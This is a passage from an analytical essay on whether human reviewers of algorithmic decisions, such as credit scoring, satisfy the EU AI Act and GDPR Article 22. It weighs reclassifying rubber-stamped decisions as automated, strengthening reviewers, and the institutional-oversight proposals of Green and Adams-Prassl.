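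The act has other gaps. A lending system that only follows fixed rules written by managers, like those in the German study, may not count as AI. A provider may also assess its own system as posing no significant risk, for example because it isn't meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too heavily on such a system anyway, and that no authority checks the provider's assessment in advance.

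Laux and Ruschemeier argue, based on the SCHUFA judgment, that a deployer that meets both articles may still be taking solely automated decisions under the GDPR. The AI Act regulates how the provider designs the system and how the deployer organises oversight, whereas the Court of Justice looked at how strongly the final decision drew on the score.

Suppose the hypothetical lender gives its reviewer a training course, access to the payslips, full authority and a warning about automation bias, but the reviewer still refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants because of their scores. The lender could show an inspector everything that Article 26(2) requires, and the score could still count as the decision under Article 22.

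Unlike the bank in SCHUFA, the hypothetical lender calculates its own score, but the Austrian ruling on the AMS suggests that this would not exempt it from the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions. Lenders would be unwise to treat compliance with the AI Act as a defence under the GDPR.

### Reclassify, strengthen or stop relying on the reviewer

The easiest remedy is for a regulator or court to treat a rubber-stamped decision as automated, so that the deployer owes people the safeguards that apply to automated decisions. Wagner proposed this for reviews that fall below a minimum standard. The EDPS goes a little further and recommends a "presumption of automation by default" where reviewers rely heavily on a system, though it offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

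Reclassification could even be practical for the invented lender. If it refuses 200 of its 400 daily applicants and one in ten of those refused contests the decision, spending 20 minutes on each contested case would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, which one reviewer could do in a day. The lender would need the same number of staff as it does for 72-second approvals, but the reviewer would be examining only cases that applicants had contested.

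The drawback is that nobody reviews the other 180 refusals. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, and people who don't understand a refusal are unlikely to contest it. A deployer could also rubber-stamp the appeals. Some deployers, such as an employment office without a suitable law authorising automation, would have to stop altogether.

Strengthening the reviewer protects people who would never appeal. The lender would need 17 reviewers instead of one, so this remedy suits a few serious decisions, such as dismissals, better than thousands of small loans. The EDPS suggests showing reviewers examples of the system's failures during training, which research has found can reduce automation bias. It also suggests having a second person judge the case without seeing the first person's answer. Uber's two reviewers might have been more convincing if they had worked that way and had not both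 started from the fraud flag.

Other improvements can backfire. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians in which incorrect treatment recommendations did more harm when they came with simple, readable explanations. It also cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who warn against assuming that people and machines will cover each other's weaknesses. They call this assumption the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists like Paul Fitts's of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". An applicant can end up facing the weaknesses of both when a slow reviewer adds personal bias to a flawed score.

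*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues against treating the reviewer as the main safeguard. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto junior staff.

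Green instead proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that any planned human review works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval before using the system. An agency should not use a system that violates fundamental rights or is unsuited to the task, even with a human reviewer.

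This would have helped in Poland, where jobseekers did not know how the scoring worked. It would be harder to apply to the invented lender, which has no electorate to approve its software. The German passenger analysts also suggest that review can work, at least for simple tasks such as matching names. Green's demand for evidence is easier to accept. It would let an agency keep reviewers who pass a test with planted errors.

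Jeremias Adams-Prassl (spelled Adam-Prassl on the 2026 paper) also wants to move beyond the person in the loop. *Should we ban automated decisions?* (Adams-Prassl, 2025) sets out the alternatives in more detail. People affected by a system could help shape it before a deployer uses it ("before the loop"), challenge individual decisions afterwards ("after the loop"), and benefit from regular reviews of its overall effects ("above the loop"). Under this proposal, lawmakers would replace the broad rule in Article 22 with rules for particular fields, including bans on automating certain decisions, such as dismissals.

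There is a strong case for separate rules for different settings, since a fraud flag, a vitamin D test and a lorry load on a motorway have little in common. But applying a ban on automated dismissals would still require determining whether the person who clicked was really deciding. The Platform Work Directive, which Adams-Prassl considers a good case study, has the same problem. The proposal also relies on challenges after the decision, which need a competent reviewer with enough time and authority.

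A deployer can use different remedies for different decisions. The lender could plant its 50 false applications first. If the reviewer misses most of them even with access to the payslips, the lender has no good reason to keep a person on routine refusals. It could then declare those refusals automated, give applicants their rights under Article 22, and move the reviewer to the cases they contest.
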